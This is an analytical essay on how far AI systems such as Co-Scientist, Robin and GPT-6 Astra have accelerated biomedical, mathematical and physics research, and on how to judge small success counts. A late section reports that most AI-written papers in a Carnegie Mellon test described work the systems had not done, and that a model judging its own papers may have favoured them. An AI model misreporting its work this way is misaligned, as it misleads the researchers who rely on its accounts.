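Mathematicians can check a proof with few resources, but testing a hypothesis about living cells requires an experiment. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative, so laboratories have tested only a few of the hypotheses AI systems can produce. A successful test of a drug can also be misleading, because the drug may have been an obvious candidate or one of many that would have worked. It therefore helps to ask in each case whether the hypothesis was new, whether it reused a known drug or mechanism, whether it introduced a concept, and whether anyone compared the AI system's choices with human or random ones.

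### How Co-Scientist develops a hypothesis

Co-Scientist is a group of agents that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. A scientist gives it a research question, and the agents then work in a cycle:

1. Some agents write hypotheses based on the literature.
2. Others criticise them.
3. The hypotheses compete in a tournament, which ranks them.
4. The agents rewrite the better ones, and the cycle starts again.

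Language models also rank the ideas, and they are often unreliable judges. Laboratory tests are therefore much better evidence than a high rank in the tournament.

Co-Scientist's developers published three biomedical tests in *Nature* on 19 May 2026. In one, they asked it for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026) reports that Co-Scientist suggested KIRA6, which blocks an enzyme that cells use to cope with stress. Nobody had tested KIRA6 against this cancer. It killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy cells. That margin matters because many substances that kill cancer cells in a dish also harm healthy ones.

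The suggestion was new, but it did not introduce a concept because it applied a known compound with a known target to another disease. The developers also reported that Co-Scientist did well against experts and other language models in blind ratings of novelty and likely impact. Those ratings record opinions of the hypotheses. To find out whether Co-Scientist chooses drugs better than people do, a laboratory would have to run the same test on drugs chosen by Co-Scientist, by leukaemia specialists and at random.

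In another test, Co-Scientist proposed new targets for treating liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver. The targets were epigenetic, meaning they affect which genes are active. Experiments on organoids, small laboratory-grown models of human liver tissue, showed less scarring and some regrowth of liver cells.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) sets a sensible limit on what can be claimed from such results. It allows the claim that Co-Scientist, guided by experts, generated candidates that experiments in laboratory cells then supported. This is much weaker than claiming to have found a treatment, and it doesn't include a success rate.

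### The superbug case

The third test concerned the spread of genes that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Some of these genes travel on cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that exploit phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a protein shell that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. A cf-PICI can make its own shell but needs a phage's tail. Since a given tail fits only certain bacteria, researchers were puzzled that the same cf-PICIs turned up in very different species.

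A London team led by José Penadés had found the answer after years of experiments but had not yet published it. The team gave Co-Scientist the question and a little background. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, the system took two days, and its top-ranked hypothesis correctly stated that cf-PICIs use the tails of many different phages. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) says that experiments have "since" demonstrated the hypothesis, but the experiments came first. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that they deliberately chose a question that experiments had already settled. This let them check the answer at once, and Co-Scientist could not have copied it from a published paper.

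It could have come close, though. Penadés said all the pieces had been published separately and the system put them together. His team already knew that cf-PICIs acquire tails from phages, but thought this happened only when the phage was infecting the same cell. The team later discovered that cf-PICIs can also pick up loose tails outside cells. The remaining step was therefore to see that cf-PICIs could get tails from more sources than anyone had assumed.

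Co-Scientist may have taken that step because it overlooked the supposed restriction, as newcomers to a field sometimes do to their benefit. That would be less impressive than recognising the restriction and finding a reason to doubt it. The team could test which happened by stating the restriction in the prompt and seeing whether Co-Scientist still proposed the idea.

Co-Scientist ranked the right answer first among its five suggestions. A random ranking would have done the same one time in five, so this is only weak evidence that the system can identify its best hypothesis. Penadés said that the other four also made sense and that his team had never considered one of them, which it then began to investigate. That suggestion could matter more to the question of novelty than the top-ranked one, because if experiments confirm it, Co-Scientist will have contributed something new to the specialists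 as well as to the system.

The comparison with human researchers is unusually direct because Co-Scientist and the team arrived at the same mechanism. But the team also chose the question, gathered much of the earlier evidence and did the experiments that confirmed the answer, so the AI system's two days and the team's years were not spent on the same work. A single question also can't establish a success rate. If fifty laboratories with unpublished results each gave Co-Scientist a question before publishing, the answers would show how often it succeeds.

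### Robin and a drug for the eye

Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, also appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026. It connects three agents. Crow writes short literature reviews, Falcon writes longer ones, and Finch analyses experimental data. People do the experiments and upload the measurements, and Robin uses Finch's analysis to propose the next round.

Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) first used their AI system, Robin, to search for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. After reviewing 151 papers, Robin proposed ten disease mechanisms and ways to test drugs against them. Its top choice was to help certain cells behind the retina absorb debris, a process called phagocytosis. Robin then drew on about 400 papers to propose 30 existing drugs, and a language model ranked them in a tournament.

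The researchers tested the top five drugs. Only Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, succeeded. Robin then proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

The number of drugs the team tried is hard to establish. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), the team's own account, reports that the first round tested ten drugs rather than five. The methods section of the 2025 preprint lists 20 treatments, counting one combination of two drugs as a single treatment, which fits two rounds of ten better than a round of five followed by one of ten. The number of successes is also unclear, because Y-27632 and ripasudil work in the same way and so are closer to one successful hypothesis than to two.

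The estimated size of the effect also depends on who analysed the data. Finch calculated that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human analysis gave 1.75-fold. The *Nature* paper reports 1.89-fold, according to Clinical Laboratory International. Ghareeb and colleagues present ripasudil's stronger effect compared with Y-27632 as a sign that Robin improves its hypotheses from one round to the next. But they tested ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20, and they acknowledge that a definitive comparison would require testing other doses.

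Much of the hypothesis had already been published. Earlier experiments had shown that Y-27632 increases phagocytosis in this type of cell, and Robin's literature search had found one of the papers. Other researchers had suggested ROCK blockers for the wet form of macular degeneration, which involves abnormal blood vessels. Ghareeb and colleagues say Robin was the first to propose them for the dry form because of their effect on phagocytosis. This link between known facts is new and possibly useful. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Robin's developers accept that it is not a "move-37" moment, a term that refers to a famously unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo.

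A better candidate for a new mechanism is Robin's proposal to increase phagocytosis by adjusting the cells' daily rhythm with an experimental drug, KL001. Rodriques and colleagues added the proposal to their account in May 2026 and said that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed the mechanism before. The mechanism could become a concept if other researchers find the daily rhythm a useful target in other eye diseases, but it is too early to know.

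People chose the disease, replaced the cell debris that Robin had recommended with fluorescent beads, and wrote detailed instructions for Finch. Experts also influenced the ranking. They compared pairs of Robin's hypotheses, and another model used their choices to write the judge's instructions. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten then matched the experts' top ten, compared with about 3.3 expected by chance among 30 candidates. Some agreement was to be expected because the judge's instructions were based on experts' preferences.

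The experiments compared each drug with the solvent alone, which shows whether a drug has an effect but not whether Robin is good at choosing drugs. If one in ten plausible drugs increased phagocytosis in this test, fifteen picked at random would have a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of including at least one that worked, and twenty would have an 88% chance. The real share is unknown, and testing a second set of drugs chosen at random or by eye specialists would have provided a baseline. The *Nature* paper estimates that Robin cut the intellectual work of one cycle from about 900 human hours to under two. That time saving is a strong argument for using Robin even if its choices are no better than an expert's.

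### Ninety-two designs from the Virtual Lab

The Virtual Lab gives language models the roles of specialists in a research team. Its agents designed 92 nanobodies, small antibody-like proteins, to attach to the virus that causes COVID-19, and people then made and tested them. The Brighter Side News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* lists the Virtual Lab among related projects.

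The Virtual Lab's 92 nanobody designs all came from one project with one purpose, so the share that works is mainly a success rate for that project's approach. They were not 92 separate hypotheses, and their number overstates how much larger this test was than Robin's. The designs have new sequences, but the type of protein, its target and the reason for expecting it to work were all familiar. A new concept would have to come from the design method rather than from any one nanobody. The natural baseline would be an equal number of designs by protein engineers, or of random changes to known nanobodies.

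### The Chalmers yeast system

At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, robots carry out much of the laboratory work too. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* that their system produced 1,933 hypotheses about baker's yeast. The system used a language model only after it had generated these hypotheses.

The team began with a database of about 60,000 known facts about yeast. A program searched it for patterns and expressed them as 735 logical rules, such as one that picks out cells with low resistance to lithium. A statistical model then linked the rules to measured levels of 16 amino acids, and each link was a hypothesis. Language models designed experiments to test the chosen hypotheses and helped turn the plans into instructions for the machines. They also suggested biological explanations, but the team made little use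 of them. People set the scope, checked the experiments for safety, prepared solutions and moved some plates.

The team reports results for nine hypotheses, one of which it checked against data it already had. Each predicted how a nutrient would change the cells' resistance to a harmful substance or condition. Three predictions were right, three were the opposite of what happened, and in the other three cases the nutrient had no clear effect. Among the six with a clear effect, the system got the direction right half the time, the rate expected by chance.

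A hypothesis also had to be right about whether the nutrient would build up inside the cells, and only one of the nine was right on both counts. It concerned caffeine, which slows yeast growth. Adding the amino acid arginine slowed growth much more than the separate effects of the two would suggest. Brunnsåker and colleagues describe this interaction as previously uncharacterised, but both substances were already known to affect the same growth-control system in yeast.

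Another success came after the system tested glutamate on yeast cells exposed to formic acid and the result contradicted the prediction. A statistical model then searched the chemical measurements from that experiment for substances linked to better growth. The team tested the highest-ranked one it had in stock, aminoadipate, and found that it partly protected the cells, which the team says nobody had shown before. But aminoadipate and formic acid are each very toxic to yeast, so their combined effect is harder to interpret.

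These are new results about particular pairs of substances, but none is yet a concept. The study has one advantage over Robin's, because most experiments included a second amino acid as a control to test whether the effect was specific to one nutrient. In the glutamate experiment, the control protected the cells far more than glutamate did. Without that control, the team might have concluded that glutamate had a special role. The controls don't test whether the system chooses better hypotheses than a yeast biologist would.

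Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine observed, in a commentary *Nature* published with the papers on Co-Scientist and Robin, that the two systems' confirmed hypotheses mostly recombine facts from the literature. The same is broadly true of the yeast results. Much human research in biology also recombines known facts, especially the search for new uses of old drugs. Still, this makes the experiments much stronger evidence that AI can produce results than that it can produce concepts.

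### What three successes out of five can show

Suppose that a laboratory tests five AI hypotheses and three succeed. The observed success rate is 60%, but the underlying rate could be very different. If each hypothesis independently has a probability p of success, the chance of exactly three successes is

10 × p³ × (1 − p)²

where 10 is the number of ways to choose which three succeed.

| True success rate | Chance of exactly three successes in five |
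|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 30% | 13% |
| 60% | 35% |
| 90% | 7% |

A system that is right 30% of the time and one that is right 90% of the time could both easily produce three successes in five. The standard 95% confidence interval excludes only true success rates that would give a result this high, or this low, less than 2.5% of the time. For three successes in five, it runs from about 15% to 95%. For 60 in 100, it runs from about 50% to 70%. In the yeast experiments, three of six predicted directions were correct, which gives an interval of 12% to 88%. The system that made those predictions could therefore be usually right, no better than chance or usually wrong.

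Comparing AI with people is harder still, because both success rates are uncertain. If scientists also tested five of their own hypotheses and only one succeeded, the AI system, with three successes in five, would appear three times as good. Yet if the two sets were equally good and four of the ten hypotheses succeeded overall, the AI system would lead by at least that much by chance about 26% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 40%, a trial would need nearly 100 hypotheses from each side.

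Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume independent tests and a fair sample. Two ROCK blockers are likely to succeed or fail together. Laboratories also test the candidates they consider most promising, so the results are little evidence about the rest of the list. Projects that find nothing are also less likely to be published, which makes the published success rate too high.

Automated laboratories could make larger trials affordable. The Chalmers team has more than 1,900 untested hypotheses and could test a random sample of them alongside an equal number from yeast biologists. That trial would mainly compare the biologists' hypotheses with ones generated by logical rules and statistics, so testing language models would require a third set written by a language model.

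## How AI's capacity for discovery varies across fields and tasks

In 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics, but machine learning papers by AI agents seldom introduced a new concept, and laboratories have confirmed only a handful of AI hypotheses about living cells. Differences this large should show up in each field's record of discoveries. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, collected such records in August 2026 for *How much has discovery accelerated?*. METR found a sharp rise in reports of software vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers may be able to exploit), a smaller acceleration in mathematics, and no clear change in records for algorithms.

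### Looking for a change in slope

METR plotted discoveries over time and checked whether the line became steeper from about January 2026, when it thought the effects of AI might become visible. It counted any advance in public knowledge, so it didn't have to decide whether a person or a model deserved the credit, and it could pick up undisclosed help from AI. The counts mostly cover results rather than concepts, since newly found software flaws are usually of a familiar kind.

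| Record | Before 2026 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Vulnerabilities in cURL, which transfers data | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Vulnerabilities in the browser Firefox | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| Solutions to Ben Green's 100 open problems in mathematics | 13 in 2019–2025 | 3 by August, one of them partial |
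| Playing strength of the chess program Stockfish | about 50 Elo points a year | no clear change |

Small counts can rise by chance. At the earlier rate, mathematicians would solve about 1.2 of Green's problems in eight months. If solutions arrive at random, there is about a 13% chance of three or more in that period, so the rise is weak evidence that the rate increased. OpenSSL's 2025 rate would give about 3.6 vulnerabilities by early August, and chance does not plausibly explain the 39.

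Even a clear rise in the count may exaggerate the rise in important discoveries. Of cURL's 36 vulnerabilities, 22 were of low severity. The number of more serious ones still rose from 2 to 14, but AI is credited with only three of those 14 in the records. METR also quotes the security company VulnCheck, which found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, while the number known to have been exploited grew by 10%. Attackers may take months to exploit a flaw, so that gap could narrow.

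A change in slope also doesn't show what caused it. Microsoft disclosed 1,927 vulnerabilities by 11 August, compared with 1,243 in all of 2025, but AI is credited with just 1.3% of them in the records. Either the records leave out most of AI's contribution or something else, such as more people looking, explains much of the increase. In mathematics, the rate of solutions to Erdős problems had already risen in 2024, and METR has no good explanation for that. METR took the dates from the papers cited on Thomas Bloom's website, although Bloom warns that the site is not a record of when people solved the problems. AI agents collected and analysed all the data, and METR expects that some mistakes remain.

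The algorithm records surprised METR, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported in January that a simple model improved on the best known answer to every optimisation problem they tried, at trivial cost. AI is credited with five contributions to the nanoGPT competition, in which people try to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. These contributions make up a fairly small share of the progress. Hiverge used an AI system to cut the record time for training an image classifier by about 23%, but earlier records had sometimes fallen by similar amounts. Stockfish's developers have credited a language model with one change, which made the chess program 0.6% faster.

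Some of these records could not have shown an acceleration even if there was one. Gurobi, a commercial program for solving problems such as scheduling, gets one major release a year, and METR's series ends with the 2025 release, too early to show the change in slope METR was looking for.

### Which counts are out of date

Several of METR's counts in mathematics are out of date after the autumn's results. In its note, METR listed six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems as open and none as solved with AI. Since then, AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and settle the Navier–Stokes problem, so four remain open. Both problems are also on Stephen Smale's 1998 list, for which METR counted one solution with AI, and the Riemann hypothesis is on David Hilbert's 1900 list, for which it counted none. The "Riemann result" quoted in the note is only the partial progress that Claude made in August.

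The Millennium list, which METR had called too sparse to show a trend, had one solution in the 26 years to 2025 and then two in three months. That is hard to attribute to chance. At the old rate, the probability of two or more solutions in a single year would be below 0.1%. The rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single solution, but no plausible value would make two solutions in three months likely. However, AI companies and their mathematicians chose these problems partly because they were famous, so the list probably overstates how much mathematics as a whole has accelerated.

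METR found that people had proved every improvement to the exponent that describes how fast computers can multiply very large matrices. That finding may also be out of date, because OpenAI's October release included a faster method of matrix multiplication.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

METR records only public discoveries and suspects that companies are making others privately. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, gives a partial view of work inside the company. It estimates how often coding agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them without help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

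The rate depended heavily on the kind of work. The figures for technical questions and environments come from a Russian news report on OpenAI's findings, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
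| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Monitoring a training run mostly means noticing familiar signs of trouble, and writing code to serve models means making it work within a large existing system. Neither task normally requires a discovery, so the figures measure how well agents carry out parts of research. The figures also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers learned which tasks agents usually fail and stopped assigning them, the success rate would rise even with the same model. If they began to assign harder tasks as the models improved, the rate would understate the improvement.

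Agents have a much smaller role in choosing what to study. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's data up to August, researchers increasingly used agents at every stage of research but rarely for high-level planning. The data cover only what researchers asked agents to do, so they don't show how well agents would have planned. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists weak research judgment and poor planning of experiments among the remaining problems.

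### Physics calculations and the choice of a question

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested a later stage of research, when someone has already turned a question into a calculation. Theoretical physicists contributed 50 unpublished problems, each with an answer that was easy to check and hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 right at an average cost of $2.33 each.

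Many of the problems alter a calculation from a recent paper. In one, an agent must take a published calculation about a black hole in five dimensions and work out the equivalent result in four. It has to find the right equations, adapt them, and solve them numerically, avoiding errors at points where the equations break down. This took one of the original paper's authors about a day. The answers are new but the methods are known, and Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems. They had advised contributors to publish any important results instead of donating them to the test.

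The score is remarkable within those limits. Several answers were first marked wrong only because the experts' own solutions contained errors. GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 problems without web search, which suggests it has memorised much of the literature. Each agent attempted the full set only once under each condition, so small differences in score may be due to chance. Some experts had also used AI to solve their own problems, so the companies' systems may already have been exposed to some of the answers.

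The only problem that no agent solved was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, the reverse of the other problems. This is closer to how a physicist infers a law from data. However, the problem's wording is slightly misleading, and a single failure can't show that models are bad at such inferences.

Chandra and colleagues think agents still lack physicists' sense of which problems are interesting. When they asked agents for new problems, the agents concentrated on details that people might find dull. Good researchers who get stuck often switch to a simpler problem that is equally interesting, and the agents were poor at this too. Chandra and colleagues present these as impressions they could not quantify, so the weakness is much less well supported than the strength.

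*AI and Chiral Fermions*, a physics paper from October, describes how a researcher and an AI model divided the work. The particle theorist Nathaniel Craig, who was visiting OpenAI, wanted to put the theory of the weak nuclear force on a grid of points to give it an exact mathematical definition. Of the nearly 60 proposals for doing this, he chose one that Martin Lüscher had worked out for a simpler case in 1998 and suggested how to extend it. After several rounds of revision with outside experts, GPT-6 Astra led the proof. Craig had apparently never published on the subject, so the model supplied much of the specialist knowledge, while he picked the problem and the starting strategy.

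### Why some fields have moved faster

Several explanations could account for these differences, and METR suggests most of them. They make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Some fields have cheap, reliable checks | AI speeds up every field in which a program can quickly test an answer |
| People spend more on attempts in some fields | Equal budgets would shrink the differences between fields |
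| Developers train models more for some fields | Training for a neglected field raises success there, even with the same number of attempts |
| Companies keep some discoveries secret | Private records show faster progress than public ones, mainly where discoveries are commercially valuable |
| Some fields keep better records | Better dates and counts reveal an acceleration in fields that now look flat |

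When answers are easy to check, a system that is usually wrong can succeed by trying many times. Suppose a model makes 500 independent attempts at a problem, each with a 1% chance of being right, while an expert makes three attempts, each with a 40% chance. A checker accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. The user then picks one of the accepted answers at random. The table shows the probability of ending up with a right answer.

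| Wrong answers that the checker accepts | Model, 500 attempts | Expert, 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 78% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 78% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% | 73% |
| All (no real check) | 1% | 40% |

With a perfect checker, the model's chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99%. If the checker accepts one wrong answer in ten, the accepted answers include about 5 right ones and 50 wrong ones on average, so a random choice among them is right only 9% of the time. Even five million attempts would not help, because right and wrong answers would increase in the same proportion. The model loses its lead once the checker accepts more than about 3 wrong answers in 1,000.

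Lean is close to a perfect checker for formal proofs, and a working attack is strong evidence of a software vulnerability, but there is no equivalent test for a new concept.

This explanation doesn't fit the algorithm records. A program can time a nanoGPT training run or play Stockfish against an older version, so progress there should have sped up too. One reason it hasn't may be that these checks are less precise than they seem. Most improvements to a strong chess program are so small that it takes thousands of games to distinguish them from luck. Engineers have also been refining these programs for years, and may have left fewer easy gains than there are in old code that nobody had searched thoroughly for flaws. OpenAI's task figures don't fit the explanation either, because agents completed less of the work on code that serves models than almost any other kind, even though engineers can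 test that code by running it.

Spending explains part of the rise in vulnerabilities found. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing them. But people have also spent heavily on nanoGPT. METR quotes the AI researcher Jerry Tworek as saying that many tokens had gone into it, with "not much coming out of it yet". To separate the effect of spending from that of ability, someone would have to give the same models the same budget in each field and compare the results.

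Companies seldom disclose how much they train their models for each subject, so outsiders can't easily judge training effort. Secrecy is a plausible explanation for methods of building AI. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped make its models generate text over 15% more efficiently, and Anthropic limited what its Claude Fable 5 model would do for outsiders trying to build frontier models. Secrecy doesn't explain Stockfish, because its code is public and its developers have no reason to hide a stronger version. Poor records don't explain it either, because a tester plays 20,000 games between every new build and the same opponent. For the other algorithms, secrecy and poor records both remain possible explanations.

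### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's stronger performance on tasks with easily checked results and its weaker performance on open-ended work, in which someone must decide what to try, what would count as evidence and when to give up. They still expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and regard it as a transformative technology.

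Their main evidence is the trial by Kirgis and colleagues, including Kapoor and Narayanan, in which experts rejected both papers that agents had written on open research questions. The agents did all the engineering unaided, including debugging rented computers and running hundreds of experiments. An automated reviewer rejected all of the roughly fifteen drafts and raised many of the experts' objections. This might mean models recognise weak research better than they can fix it, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked equally accurate because both papers were bad.

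A larger test at Carnegie Mellon University supports the same conclusion. Inc. Russia reports that nine AI systems each wrote papers on 15 open problems set by scientists from US national laboratories, in subjects such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, usually because they described work that the system had not done. GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of 50 physics calculations correctly, and 11 of its 15 papers passed the integrity check. It also wrote the only paper judged complete. However, GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and may have favoured its own papers, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two-thirds of the time.

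People chose the questions in both tests, so poor taste in problems can't explain the failures. The length of the work doesn't seem to fully explain them either. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, with one avoidable intervention by a person. That job was long and messy, but it had a clear end point, the app's appearance in the store.

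These findings are good evidence of a gap but much weaker evidence that it is growing. Showing growth would require repeated measurements of open-ended work with successive models. Stronger models have appeared since Kirgis and colleagues ran their trial. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the trials regularly, and two of them acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position in this debate, and say they would like people who disagree to help run future trials.

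The best evidence against a growing gap comes from OpenAI's researchers. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports accounts from those who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. They credited humans with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

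Choosing how to pretrain a model is open-ended work, so this is a real advance in only two months. However, the evidence comes from a few people's recollections at a company that sells the agent, and researchers in post-training and safety still credited people with every idea they named. Even so, one of the researchers had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. Outside OpenAI, computer scientists judging blind preferred GPT-5.1's research proposals to GPT-4o's by a wide margin, which also suggests that AI is getting better at open-ended work.

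Both sides could be right, because the same gap can grow or shrink depending on how one measures it. Suppose AI's success rate rises from 50% to 98% on verifiable tasks and from 5% to 20% on open-ended ones. The difference between the two rates grows from 45 percentage points to 78, but their ratio falls from 10 to about 5. Someone asking whether AI can replace a researcher might care more about the 20%, while someone asking how fast AI is improving would notice that the success rate on open-ended tasks has quadrupled.

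### Forecasting from success in mathematics

Before the Riemann proof, some people treated the problem as a warning sign for AI in general. Understanding AI quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, calling it the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The proof shows that AI can sustain a very long and difficult argument. Its implications for research in other fields depend on how closely that research resembles mathematics.

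Success in mathematics is fairly good evidence that AI will also do well on other tasks with a precise question and a reliable check. The physics calculations support this, since they come from many specialised areas and GPT-6 Astra did well in nearly all of them. The algorithm records suggest that progress may not speed up even on such tasks. Success in mathematics is much weaker evidence about research in which judging an answer takes months of argument or experiment, because making many attempts, which helped with proofs, would there produce mostly convincing mistakes.

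Forecasts of very rapid progress also need to estimate how much of research consists of checkable work. AI as Normal Technology makes this point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 60% of the work on a project a hundred times faster, the whole project goes only about 2.5 times faster. At 90% it goes about 9 times faster, and at 99% about 50 times faster. A forecast can therefore change twentyfold depending on the share of the work AI does, which nobody has measured well.

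The formula assumes that the remaining work stays the same, which may be too pessimistic. Physicists need good judgment about which calculation to do partly because each one used to take days. If ten calculations cost less than $25 in total, a physicist can run all ten and choose among the answers. The physicist then needs less judgment to choose calculations and more to assess results, although somebody still has to decide which ten to try and recognise the answer that matters.

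Predictions that AI would soon reach its limits have also been inaccurate. Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. According to Understanding AI, forecasters with strong records gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Kirgis and colleagues collected predictions from their own collaborators before the agents started work. Nine of eleven respondents wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, while ten of twelve correctly expected them to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid.
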